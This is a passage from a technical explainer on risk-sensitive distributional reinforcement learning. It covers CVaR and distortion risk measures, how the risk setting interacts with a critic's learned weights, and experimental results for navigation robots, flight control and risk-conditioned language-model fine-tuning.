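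All these rules agree when one action has the higher quantile at every level. As *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, every distortion then scores that action at least as high as the other. Conversely, if every distortion scores one action at least as high as the other, its quantiles are nowhere lower. Safe has higher quantiles below level 0.1 and Risky has higher quantiles above it, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

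### Weighting by size

A distortion weights an outcome only by its rank. If Risky's −10 became −100, CVaR at 0.2 would keep its weight at 0.5. The score would fall to −47, but each further point of loss would still lower it by half a point.

Exponential utility weights outcomes by their size. An earlier example scored returns on the curve 1 − e^(−0.1x). The same preference can be stated as a *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that the agent would find exactly as good as the gamble:

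score = −(1/c) log E[e^(−cG)]

Here G is the return and c sets the strength of the risk aversion. This is the *entropic risk measure*, which some papers define with the opposite sign. According to *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), positive values of the parameter are risk-averse, negative values are risk-seeking, and the score approaches the mean as the parameter goes to zero.

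With c = 0.1, Risky scores 2.8 and the agent chooses Safe. Making the −10 outcome slightly worse lowers the score by 0.36 per point. If that outcome is −100 instead, the score is −77 and depends almost entirely on this loss, even though its probability is still only 0.1. Each further point of loss then lowers the score by almost a full point.

A practical drawback of this sensitivity to size is that the agent's caution depends on the units of reward. Suppose the designer divides all rewards by 10, so that Safe pays 0.4 and Risky pays −1, 0.6 or 0.8. With c still at 0.1, Risky scores about 0.45 and the agent now takes it. Under CVaR at 0.2, Risky scores −0.2 and Safe scores 0.4, so the agent still chooses Safe.

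*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) points out that an estimate from a finite sample understates the true entropic risk on average, because of the logarithm. An agent that scored actions with such an estimate from 32 draws would tend to slightly overrate gambles. The CVaR rule avoids this bias because it simply averages draws from the bottom of the critic's distribution, though the critic itself may be wrong.

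### Yaari's dual theory

The difference between rank and size goes back to two theories of rational choice. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s, has agents maximise the average of some utility function. Exponential utility is one example. Its central assumption is the *independence axiom*, which Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, state for any probability distributions μ, ν and λ:

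if μ ≻ ν, then αμ + (1 − α)λ ≻ αν + (1 − α)λ, for every α strictly between 0 and 1

The sign ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". The mixture αμ + (1 − α)λ is a lottery that leads to μ with probability α and to λ otherwise. An agent that prefers Safe to Risky should still prefer Safe when there is some chance that it will get λ whichever it chooses.

CVaR violates this axiom. At η = 0.2, the agent prefers Safe to Risky, by 4 to −2. Now let α be 0.2 and let λ be a sure prize of 100. Whatever the agent chooses, it has a probability of 0.8 of winning the prize, and its choice counts only in the remaining fifth of cases:

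- With Safe, it gets 4 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.8. The worst fifth is all 4s, so the CVaR is 4.
- With Risky, it gets −10 with probability 0.02, 6 with probability 0.16, 8 with probability 0.02 and 100 with probability 0.8. The CVaR is (−0.2 + 0.96 + 0.16) / 0.2 = 4.6.

The preference has reversed because the prize pushes all of Risky's outcomes into the worst fifth. CVaR therefore averages all of them, and the agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral. An expected-utility agent's preference can't reverse this way, because the prize adds the same amount, 0.8 times its utility, to the expected utility of both options.

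The same thing can happen when a captain must choose a route before knowing the weather. If four days in five are calm and every route is equally good on those days, a rule that averages the worst fifth of outcomes picks the route with the best average over all rough days. Once the captain knows the day is rough, the same rule averages only the worst fifth of rough-day outcomes, so it would pick the cautious route. Such reversals matter more when an agent makes many choices in a row.

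People violate the independence axiom too, most famously in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles from the 1950s. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, replaced it with a condition on mixing payments instead of probabilities. In Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's version, Φ, Ψ and Υ are quantile functions, and the *dual independence axiom* is:

if Φ ≻ Ψ, then αΦ + (1 − α)Υ ≻ αΨ + (1 − α)Υ, for every α strictly between 0 and 1

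This combines the outcomes at each quantile level instead of picking one of the gambles at random. With α = 0.2 and a sure 100 for Υ, the agent receives a fifth of its gamble's outcome plus a certain 80. Safe becomes 80.8. Risky becomes 78, 81.2 or 81.6, and its CVaR at 0.2 is (78 + 81.2) / 2 = 79.6. The agent still prefers Safe, as the axiom requires. Any distortion risk measure satisfies the axiom, because it is a weighted average of quantiles with fixed weights.

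Exponential utility does not satisfy it. Dividing all rewards by 10 is the same as mixing them with a sure payment of 0 at α = 0.1, and this switched the choice from Safe to Risky.

Yaari also proved a converse. As EconPort's *The Dual Theory* summarises it, the dual axiom is combined with four ordinary conditions: only the distribution of payments matters, the agent can rank any two gambles consistently, its preferences are continuous, and it never ranks a gamble lower for being better at every level. An agent meets all five conditions if and only if it ranks gambles by applying some continuous, non-decreasing function to their probabilities and then integrating. In quantile form, this is the integral of q against dw. Such an agent is risk-averse if it is always willing to replace part of a gamble with that part's average. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that this holds if and only if w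 is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. CVaR's weight curve is concave, and so are those of the Wang and power rules at negative settings.

The utility and distortion approaches can lead to different choices, although Dabney and colleagues call them fundamentally equivalent and they are equally respectable as theories. The example with the prize shows that no utility function can reproduce CVaR at 0.2. Both theories also produce odd results. According to EconPort, the dual theory explains behaviour that expected utility can't, but creates anomalies that are the exact reverse of expected utility's.

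### The six-game Atari experiment

The IQN paper also tested how distortions affect an agent's play by running IQN on six Atari games (Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders) with several distortions in place of the mean. Two settings were risk-averse, the stronger being CVaR at 0.1. The others included the prospect-theory formula at 0.71 and a risk-seeking Wang rule at 1.5. The distortion also affected the training targets, so each setting produced its own trained network.

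Both risk-averse settings scored much higher than ordinary IQN in Asterix and Assault, though CVaR at 0.1 scored somewhat lower in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The prospect-theory rule played almost exactly like ordinary IQN. The risk-seeking rule did no better than ordinary IQN in any game and significantly worse in three of the six. The team had expected risk-seeking agents to explore more, but the differences in play didn't always match such expectations.

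It is surprising that caution raised average scores, because with perfect predictions no rule could earn a higher average return than choosing by the mean. The gains must come from something else, such as prediction errors, different experience during training, or the gap between the discounted return that the agent maximises and the undiscounted game score. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which earns more points in many games, but they leave the question open.

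The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because the reported scores are averages. A change in an agent's average score doesn't show whether it had more or fewer disastrous games. To find out whether CVaR at 0.1 avoided harm, the team would have had to compare the worst tenth of games under each rule.

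## How separate are the risk setting and the learned weights?

In the Atari experiment with IQN, every risk setting produced a different trained network. One way the setting affected the weights was through the continuation policy, the later behaviour on which a critic's predictions depend whenever an action doesn't end the episode. Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* describes two training targets that differ only in the continuation policy. The mean-greedy target uses the next action with the highest predicted mean, and the CVaR-greedy target uses the one with the highest predicted CVaR.

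In both versions, the critic learns from the whole return distribution of the chosen next action. But the two versions may choose different next actions, and when they do, the critic learns different predictions.

### An agent that can exit early

Suppose that before choosing between Safe and Risky, the agent can either exit for a guaranteed return of 3 or continue to that choice. Continuing carries no penalty, and there is no discounting. The agent acts by CVaR at level 0.2, which gives Safe a score of 4 and Risky a score of −2.

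Mean-greedy targets use the return distribution of Risky, because its mean of 4.6 is higher than Safe's 4. Going on therefore has the same predicted distribution as Risky, with a CVaR of −2, so the agent exits with 3. If the targets are CVaR-greedy, they use Safe's return instead. Going on is then worth 4, so the agent goes on, takes Safe and receives 4.

Both agents would take Safe if they reached the later choice. The agent that exits gives up 1 because it mispredicts its own later choice. More training doesn't correct this, because the mean-greedy target would still use Risky's distribution even if random exploration sometimes led the agent to the later choice and it took Safe every time.

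The size of the error depends on the risk setting:

| Level η | CVaR of going on, mean-greedy targets | What that agent does | CVaR of going on, CVaR-greedy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.22 | goes on, takes Risky | 4.22 |
| 0.7 | 3.71 | goes on, takes Safe | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | exits | 4 |
| 0.2 | −2 | exits | 4 |

At 0.9 both rules select Risky, so the two critics agree. At 0.7 the mean-greedy critic is wrong about the later choice, but its prediction is still above 3, so the agent loses nothing. The agent starts to lose from this mistake below about 0.53, where Risky's CVaR drops below 3.

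The same kind of error can make going on look too good. Suppose exiting returns 4.3, while going on leads to the later choice with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a sure prize of 100. If Risky follows, going on has a CVaR of 4.6 at level 0.2, as in the earlier example with the prize. The agent with mean-greedy targets uses this value, so it goes on. But it takes Safe if it reaches the later choice, so the true CVaR of going on is 4, and by its own measure it should have exited.

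The return distribution for going on depends on whether the agent will then take Risky or Safe. A critic that outputs a single distribution for each state and action can match only one of these two cases. Existing systems handle this in four main ways.

### Using the same rule for acting and for the targets

In the original IQN, Dabney and colleagues define the training error as

δ = r + γZ_τ′(s′, π_β(s′)) − Z_τ(s, a)

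where π_β(s′) is the action that the rule would choose in the next state. They draw the levels τ and τ′ uniformly from 0 to 1. The rule therefore selects the next action, but the critic learns that action's full distribution, including its good outcomes. So the weights don't contain a pessimistic view of what happens. They contain a prediction of the returns that a cautious agent would get.

It is easy to miss that the rule is also part of training. Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, plans the route of a spacecraft that inspects several satellites or pieces of debris. Some inspections can fail at a heavy loss, but pay more on average. A QR-DQN critic predicts the return distribution for each possible next target, and the planner picks the target with the highest score:

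score = mean − λ × variance

Risky has a variance of about 24, so this planner would prefer Safe to Risky once λ exceeds about 0.025. Abdin describes distributional learning as a way to use risk measures at decision time. But the same score also selects the next action in the training targets, so each value of λ leads to a different critic.

Lyu and Amato (2020) make a stronger claim of separation in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They train teams of agents that begin as risk-seeking, which helps the agents find plans that succeed only if everyone cooperates. They say the distortion controls how policies are derived from the value estimates and doesn't raise the estimates themselves. But in their training formula, the distorted policy chooses the next action, so the estimates do depend on the distortion.

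That formula also draws the quantile levels from the distorted range, which would have a larger effect. Suppose a cautious agent drew its levels this way, using CVaR at 0.2, and Risky were the next action. The targets would be −10 half the time and 6 the other half, so the critic would learn a mean of −2 instead of 4.6. Applying a CVaR rule to this distribution would add caution a second time and give a score of −10. Lyu and Amato reduce the distortion during training, which should make this effect fade.

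When the same risk-averse rule chooses actions and sets the critic's training targets, it indirectly shapes the critic's weights. An engineer can still replace the rule after training, but the critic's predictions will still be based on the old rule choosing any later actions. This causes no problem for the last decision of an episode, because no later action affects its return, but it can distort earlier decisions. For example, suppose an agent can exit for 4.3 or go on. A critic trained at CVaR level 0.2 would predict 4 for going on, because the old rule would not choose Risky later. After a switch to the mean rule, the agent would exit, although going on and taking Risky would average 4.6.

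The risk setting also affects the weights by changing what the agent experiences. Suppose a cautious agent normally takes Safe but chooses at random between the two actions one time in twenty. It tries Risky on one visit in forty and sees the −10 about once in 400 visits, whereas a risk-neutral agent sees it on almost one visit in ten. If an engineer later switches the cautious agent to another rule, that rule will use a prediction for Risky based on few examples.

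### Adding the risk measure only when acting

Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, keep the risk setting out of training when they teach a simulated boat to reach a goal among obstacles and unknown currents. They use IQN's training formula, in which the risk-sensitive rule chooses the next action, but they set the CVaR level to 1 throughout training, so the targets are mean-greedy. They lower the level only after training, either to a fixed value or to one that depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The distance-based level is the distance divided by 10 when an obstacle is within 10 metres, and 1 otherwise. For example, a boat 4 metres from an obstacle acts by CVaR at 0.4.

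An earlier example, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), trains a driving agent in a simulator and replaces the mean with a single quantile only during evaluation.

These systems apply caution only in the decision rule, so changing the risk formula doesn't change the weights, and no earlier cautious setting has influenced them. But the critic still predicts returns as if the agent will be risk-neutral after the current action. For example, when the boat chooses between two ways past an obstacle, it compares the returns from steering cautiously for one step and then steering for the best average return.

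At each step, the agent makes a one-step departure from a risk-neutral plan. These departures add up, so its actual behaviour may differ considerably from what the critic predicts. The agent that exits early misjudges the value of continuing because it assumes that it would act like a risk-neutral agent afterwards.

This is harmless for single decisions, such as a choice between Safe and Risky that ends the episode, because the critic needs no assumption about later actions. It is also harmless if the cautious rule and the mean rule agree on every later choice the agent could reach, because the agent then behaves as predicted. The rules agree, for instance, wherever one action is better at every quantile. For the boat, the two rules are identical in open water, but a prediction made there can still be wrong if the route later passes an obstacle. Even where the rules disagree, the error may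 be too small to change the decision, as at level 0.7 in the table.

Giving the agent more varied practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. To provide such practice, Zhang and colleagues train their variant of IQN with random weights on the quantiles. These weights affect both the agent's actions and the choice of next action in the targets. But the random variation fades during training until the weights are nearly equal. In an idealised setting, they prove that it adds at most

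2γDΔ

to the error after each update, where D is the width of the range of possible returns and Δ is the strength of the variation. As Δ goes to zero, so does this term. The agent gains experience under different attitudes to risk, but by the end of training its critic again assumes nearly risk-neutral behaviour. The cautious rule used at deployment is therefore still a one-step departure.

One way to reduce the error is to score longer plans. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plan step by step. Each plan is a sequence of the next 32 states. A critic predicts the plan's return distribution, and the CVaR of that distribution steers the process towards plans whose worst outcomes are better. If Safe and Risky lead through different states, the critic can predict separate return distributions for plans that include Safe and plans that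 include Risky, instead of a single distribution for going on.

Gong trains the critic on returns recorded in a fixed dataset. Computing the targets doesn't involve choosing a next action, so the risk setting can't affect the weights. The critic still needs a continuation policy for the time after the plan ends, which is the behavior of the agents that produced the data.

### Giving the network the risk level as an input

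A critic can make correct predictions for several risk settings if it receives the current setting as an input. Varying the setting during training isn't enough. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) draws a CVaR level between 0 and 1 at the start of each training episode and lets the engineer choose the level when the car drives. If such a system used the drawn level to select target actions but didn't give it to the critic, the critic would learn an average over the behaviors that different levels produce.

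In the exit example, let q be the share of cases in which the later action is Risky. For q up to 8/9, going on has a CVaR at level 0.2 of

(0.1q × (−10) + (0.2 − 0.1q) × 4) / 0.2 = 4 − 7q

If levels are drawn uniformly, the agent prefers Risky whenever the level is above 0.8, so q = 0.2 and the CVaR is 2.6. An agent at level 0.2 would still exit for 3, even though it would certainly have taken Safe if it had continued.

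Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, avoid this mixture by giving the level to the actor, the critic and the copy of the critic that computes the targets. One of the critic's two similar-looking inputs selects the quantile to predict, and the other specifies how cautious the agent will be from now on. For the action of going on, a well-trained critic of this kind would predict a 0.05 quantile of 4 if the agent acts at level 0.2, and −10 if it acts at level 0.9. The agent at 0.2 would then correctly go on and take Safe.

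The same recorded step can train the networks at any risk level, because the reward and next state that follow an action don't depend on that level. In one version, Choi and colleagues draw a new level each time they reuse a step.

The weights now contain behaviours with different levels of caution, and the input selects one of them. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) describes an earlier driving system of this kind and reports that its policies can be adjusted after deployment. An engineer can choose any risk level in the trained range without retraining, but changing to a different kind of risk measure requires retraining. Choi and colleagues, for example, train separate agents for CVaR and the power distortion.

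Changing the level during an episode can also make the critic's predictions wrong. Choi and colleagues keep the level fixed throughout each training episode, so the critic's predictions are based on the current level also applying later. If the level were 0.9 at the first choice and 0.2 at the second, the critic would predict Risky for the second choice, but the agent would take Safe. Adjusting the level to the distance from an obstacle, as Lin and colleagues do, would bring back this kind of error.

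A risk input is also less transparent than a formula. A formula set to CVaR at 0.2 always computes that score, but a network given 0.2 as its risk input produces the corresponding behaviour only if it has learned to link the two.

### Training an actor to maximise CVaR

A decision rule has to score every available action, which is impossible if the action is, say, a steering angle with infinitely many possible values. As Choi and colleagues explain, distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) methods therefore train an actor to produce actions with a high risk-adjusted score. *RACER* (2024), a method for fast driving, adjusts its actor to minimise

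L = −E[CVaR(Z(s, a))]

where the actor supplies the action a and the critic supplies the return distribution Z. *Every minute counts* (2026) makes a similar change to the actor's training objective for controlling the power of a wind farm.

The risk setting shapes the actor's weights directly and the critic's weights indirectly. The critic's targets use the next action the actor would take. As the actor becomes more cautious, the critic learns the returns of more cautious behaviour, and its predictions in turn train the actor. In the exit example, the actor would ideally learn to take Safe, after which the critic would learn that going on is worth 4.

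This may fail if the actor learns the two choices in the wrong order. Suppose it initially takes Risky with probability q = 0.5 at the later choice. Going on then has a CVaR of only 0.5, which favors exiting. Going on becomes better than exiting only when q drops below one seventh, but an actor that usually exits gets little practice at the later choice.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar failure in a small maze. A short path to the goal had a low probability of a very high cost, while a longer path had a fixed, acceptable cost. The risk-neutral agent took the short path, but the risk-averse agent took neither. The researchers think the risk-averse agent explored too little and overestimated the cost of the long path. They therefore added a separate exploration policy that uses optimistic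 estimates of reward and cost, and their agent then found the long path.

Changing the CVaR level in the training formula has no effect on an actor that is already trained, so a different level requires more training. An engineer can still add controls outside the network. *RACER*, for example, limits the actor's output to cautious actions at first and gradually relaxes the limits. These limits are separate from the weights, but they don't change the risk measure that the actor learned to maximise.

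### How far the claim of separation holds

| Arrangement | Where the caution is | Later behaviour the critic assumes | What can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for acting and targets | The rule and the critic's weights | The rule used in training | The rule, but the predictions still assume the old one |
| Risk measure only when acting | The rule | Risk-neutral, or that of the dataset | The rule, but later choices may not match the predictions |
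| Risk level as an input | The weights, with the level selecting the behaviour | The same level until the episode ends | The level, within the trained range |
| Actor trained to maximise CVaR | The actor's weights and, indirectly, the critic's | The actor's own behaviour | Nothing in the learned risk preference |

The risk setting is most separate from the learned weights when the risk measure is used only to choose actions, because the setting then has no influence on the weights. For the same reason, the critic can mispredict a cautious agent's returns. If the training targets use the same rule, the risk formula is still separate from the weights, but the predictions it uses depend on the risk setting. Giving the network the risk setting as an input makes the caution adjustable but doesn't separate it from the weights. An ordinary actor trained with CVaR has the risk setting built into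 its weights.

CVaR-greedy targets correct the mistake in the exit example, but Lim and Malik prove that they don't guarantee the best CVaR for a whole episode. If a critic doesn't take the risk setting as an input, its learned weights can be completely separate from the setting and still give correct predictions only if changing the setting doesn't change the agent's later behaviour.

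## What happens when the risk setting is changed after training?

In the exit example with mean-greedy targets, lowering the CVaR level from 0.7 to 0.2 makes the agent exit and collect 3 instead of 4, which is worse even by its own cautious measure. The same can happen in a robot or a language model, so besides showing that the setting changes behaviour, an experiment has to count the bad outcomes and compare them with those of a simpler or less cautious system.

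### One trained boat at several CVaR levels

Lin and colleagues' simulated boat suits this test because it is trained risk-neutrally and only its decision rule changes afterwards. They ran one trained IQN at fixed CVaR levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and with the level that falls as the boat approaches an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 150 layouts at each difficulty. The easy layouts have 6 obstacles and 4 whirlpools that the boat can't observe, and the hard ones have 10 obstacles and 8 such whirlpools.

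| CVaR level | Success, easy | Mean reward, easy | Success, hard | Mean reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 75.8 | 73.3% | 48.0 |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 75.3 | 67.3% | 39.8 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | −39.3 | 43.3% | −7.1 |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | −117.2 | 17.3% | −92.7 |
| Set by distance | 92.7% | 76.1 | 74.0% | 45.9 |

The setting changes behaviour, but strong caution made bad outcomes far more common. At level 0.25, only 1.3% of the easy runs ran out of time, so about 68% must have ended in a collision or outside the permitted area, which the study also counts as a collision. At level 1, 7.3% ended this way. Successful trips at 0.25 took 83 seconds on average instead of 35 and used less energy, so the boat seems to have moved hesitantly, which isn't safe in a current.

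Zhang and colleagues blame the rule, which at a setting of 0.25 ignores the better three quarters of each distribution. If every action has a similar worst quarter, the rule scores them about the same, even if one usually reaches the goal. Another possible cause is that the critic predicts returns under risk-neutral behaviour after the current action.

The paper's own variant of IQN, which trains with random quantile weights that fade over time, helps separate these explanations. Its critic's value estimates also end up based on nearly risk-neutral behaviour, yet at level 0.5 it succeeded in 94.7% of easy runs and 82.7% of hard ones. So the wrong assumption about later behaviour can't be the whole reason ordinary IQN did so badly at 0.5. At 0.25 the variant did even worse than IQN, succeeding in 8.7% of runs at each difficulty.

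The variant did best with its own rule, which scores each action by its least favourable plausible weighting. On the hard layouts it succeeded in 130 of 150 runs, against 124 when the same network chose by the mean, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule's setting was also very mild, because the researchers used validation runs to choose how far the weights could depart from equality. It could raise the weight on Risky's −10 only from 0.1 to about 0.13, whereas CVaR at level 0.2 raises it to 0.5.

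Setting the level by distance avoids the collapse because the boat is fully risk-neutral in open water, but it isn't clear that this helps. In the table it made almost no difference. In *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), IQN's success rates in three test conditions were 37%, 50% and 61% with the mean rule, and 31%, 36% and 46% with the distance-based one. Collisions rose slightly in all three, and timeouts rose from 2–6% to 9–16%. In their work on regularising quantiles, however, Zhang and colleagues found that both IQN and their modified version navigated better with the distance-based level. Overlapping teams wrote all three papers about much the same task, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in training and test conditions. An engineer would need to test this rule on the particular trained network before relying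 on it.

### Cars, drones and walking robots

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* reported a more favourable result from an early driving experiment in which only the decision rule changed after training. The cautious version did better than the mean-greedy one on almost every safety measure, such as the distance driven between infractions. The exception was collisions with other cars, although their impact was half as severe, a benefit that a count of collisions would have missed.

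The indoor drone experiment of Zhang and colleagues shows a clearer trade-off. The drone has only four distance sensors and flies among up to 11 obstacles. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary IQN with a CVaR level drawn at random for each episode, as in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, and trained the variant with its fading random weights instead.

| Network and rule | Success | Collisions |
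|---|---|---|
| IQN, best fixed level (0.5) | 70.2% | 6.2% |
| IQN, level set by distance | 63.3% | 8.0% |
| Variant, best fixed level (1) | 84.0% | 7.5% |
| Variant, level set by distance | 75.7% | 5.2% |

For the variant, setting the risk level by distance reduced collisions by about 2 percentage points and success by about 8. The share of flights that ended in neither rose from 8.5% to 19%. This may be a good trade if a collision destroys the drone and an unfinished flight only wastes a battery charge. For ordinary IQN, the same rule increased collisions and reduced success. The best risk level also depended on how the network was trained, since one network did best at 0.5 and the other at 1.

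In other robots, the network takes the risk level as an input. Choi and colleagues report that their navigation agents could adapt to a wide range of risk measures at run time, and that they were safer and performed better than the baselines. Zhang and colleagues' related-work survey describes a 2024 controller for four-legged robots that trains with varying risk parameters and produces gaits from risk-averse to risk-seeking. This range shows that the input changes how the robot walks, but an engineer still needs to know with which gait the robot falls least often. The survey also lists Quantile QT-Opt, an earlier system for robotic grasping that compares several distortions of a quantile critic's output.

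### Adapting the level automatically

Since no fixed risk level suits every situation, some researchers let an algorithm choose it. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that picks a new level at every step based on how unfamiliar the state is. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The copy is accurate in states the agent has visited often and poor in new ones, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. In simulated locomotion tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to a factor of 7 compared with risk-neutral agents or agents with a fixed risk level.

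Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, adapt the level during learning. Their system doesn't fit any of the four arrangements neatly, because it is risk-neutral about the return distribution and applies CVaR to the disagreement among several networks that estimate the same mean return. This disagreement reflects a lack of experience and should shrink with practice, whereas the spread of Risky would remain. For each state and action, the algorithm looks for the level α that minimises

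Σ |ρ_α(X_t) − ρ_α(X_{t+1})|

where X_t is the set of estimates after t steps and ρ_α is its CVaR. It therefore prefers the level at which the score would have changed least over the training so far. A small random term in each choice limits how much worse the algorithm can do, on average, than the best single level in hindsight, and this gap grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. The sum measures how stable the scores are, so minimising it doesn't directly minimise collisions.

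The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone with 500 flights at each of three obstacle densities. Each cell gives the success rate and then the collision rate:

| Agent | Density 2 | Density 6 | Density 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN at CVaR level 0.5 | 88% / 5% | 70% / 15% | 48% / 32% |
| IQN at level 1 | 88% / 4% | 74% / 10% | 52% / 25% |
| TOP | 90% / 1% | 78% / 5% | 60% / 26% |
| DRL-ORA | 92% / 6% | 81% / 13% | 64% / 28% |

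DRL-ORA reached the target most often, but it also collided slightly more often than risk-neutral IQN at every density. Each increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that DRL-ORA made flying safer. It succeeded more often because fewer of its flights ended with neither success nor collision. At density 12, 8% ended this way, compared with 23% for risk-neutral IQN. TOP, a 2021 method that switches between optimistic and pessimistic estimates from episode to episode, had far fewer collisions at the two lower densities. The fixed cautious level had more collisions than risk-neutral IQN at all three densities.

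### Cautious actors in flight and driving

Systems that train an actor on a risk measure give better evidence for caution, but their risk setting can't be changed after training. In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) trained three kinds of agent, ten of each, to control the pitch and roll of a simulated Cessna Citation II. The three kinds were an ordinary actor-critic, a risk-neutral one with a distributional critic, and a risk-averse one that used the Wang distortion at −0.5.

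On ordinary manoeuvres, the average returns were −149, −122 and −118, with standard deviations of 177, 32 and 31. The large gain in consistency came from the distributional critic, since the risk-neutral version had it too. Risk aversion added almost no benefit here, but it did not reduce returns.

The two agents behaved differently when the researchers commanded a 45° pitch that the aircraft couldn't hold without stalling. The risk-neutral agent kept deflecting the elevator, began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent held its angle of attack at 10° and kept climbing, but it collected less reward over the episode because it stopped following the command. Risk-averse agents are supposed to trade reward for safety in this way, though this result comes from a single manoeuvre. Seres and colleagues point out that the system does not use the return distribution after training.

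More recent methods of this kind also aim to protect the actor from a mistaken critic. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn from recorded data and warn that a small error in the predicted returns can cause a large error in the estimated risk. Their actor therefore minimises the worst risk among all distributions that lie close to the critic's prediction and have a given mean and standard deviation. They use several critics to set the allowed distance, which grows when the critics disagree. In finance and driving tests, this reduced risk by 11.2% to 18.5% compared with the best of the earlier methods, which were also designed to avoid bad outcomes.

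Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combine a CVaR-trained actor with an adjustable safeguard for simulated junctions without traffic lights. The CVaR level stays fixed. A separate safety filter corrects the actor's commands, and its strictness depends on the uncertainty of the critics:

σ_total = √(σ_epi² + σ_ale²)

Here σ_epi is how much the critics disagree about an action's CVaR, and σ_ale is the spread within their predicted bad tails. The full system outperformed other safe-driving methods in both normal and unusual traffic, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of CVaR from that of the filter.

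### A language model with an adjustable risk level

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to give answers that score higher on average. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average with CVaR, but their method needs a separate model for each risk level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the risk level as an input. The language model is the actor here, so its risk-averse behavior is stored in its weights.

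For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to improve is

G = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x, α) / π_ref(y | x))

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training at level α, and π_ref is the original model. The second term discourages the model from moving too far from the original. At α = 0.2, training tries to raise the average G of the worst fifth of the answers to each prompt. The method doesn't learn a full return distribution, because CVaR has an equivalent form that needs only one extra number:

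CVaR = max over h of { h − (1/α) E[max(h − G, 0)] }

For Risky at level 0.2, the maximum is at h = 6, where the shortfall is 16 with probability 0.1. The result is 6 − 1.6/0.2 = −2, as before. A small network predicts h for each prompt and level, and the language model learns from how far its answers fall below that threshold.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the model the level. One adds a sentence about it to the prompt. The other two add a correction to the weights, either in the final output layer or in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. The correction mixes five learned sets of changes in proportions that depend on α. Both weight-based versions followed the level more reliably than the prompt-based one, and the attention version was slightly better than the output-layer one. In Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters,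 the attention version added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to training time.

The models trained at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used the levels in between. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers and averaged the scores of the worst ones. These are the Pythia-70M results on a safety task, where higher scores mean less harmful answers:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
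|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Original, level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable, level set to match | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

A test that changed the level but always scored the worst 20% of answers shows that the setting controls how bad those answers are. The score was 8.55 at level 0.16, 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46. The rise from left to right doesn't show that the setting works, because it appears even for models without a setting. The worst 80% of answers includes better ones than the worst 20%.

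The adjustable model performs far better than the original model with a prompt, and better in the tail than a model trained only at 0.9. But its lead over a model trained only at 0.1, the most cautious level, is at most 0.06, while scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs. On this task, a developer could train once at the most cautious level with almost no loss in performance.

A likely reason is that the bad outcomes here come from the model's own random choice of words. An agent that chooses Risky cannot control whether it gets −10, but a language model can stop writing its worst answers. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it from always giving the highest-scoring answer to a prompt. If it did, its worst fifth of answers would be as good as its average, and every CVaR level would favour the same behaviour.

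Completing film reviews in a positive tone involved more of a trade-off. On the worst 80% of answers, the model trained only at a risk setting of 0.1 scored 0.79, while the adjustable model scored 0.90. The model trained only at 0.9 scored 0.89 on the same measure, but on the worst 20% it scored 0.29, while the adjustable model scored 0.67. On this task, one adjustable model replaced two specialised ones, although scores varied by 0.2 or more between runs.

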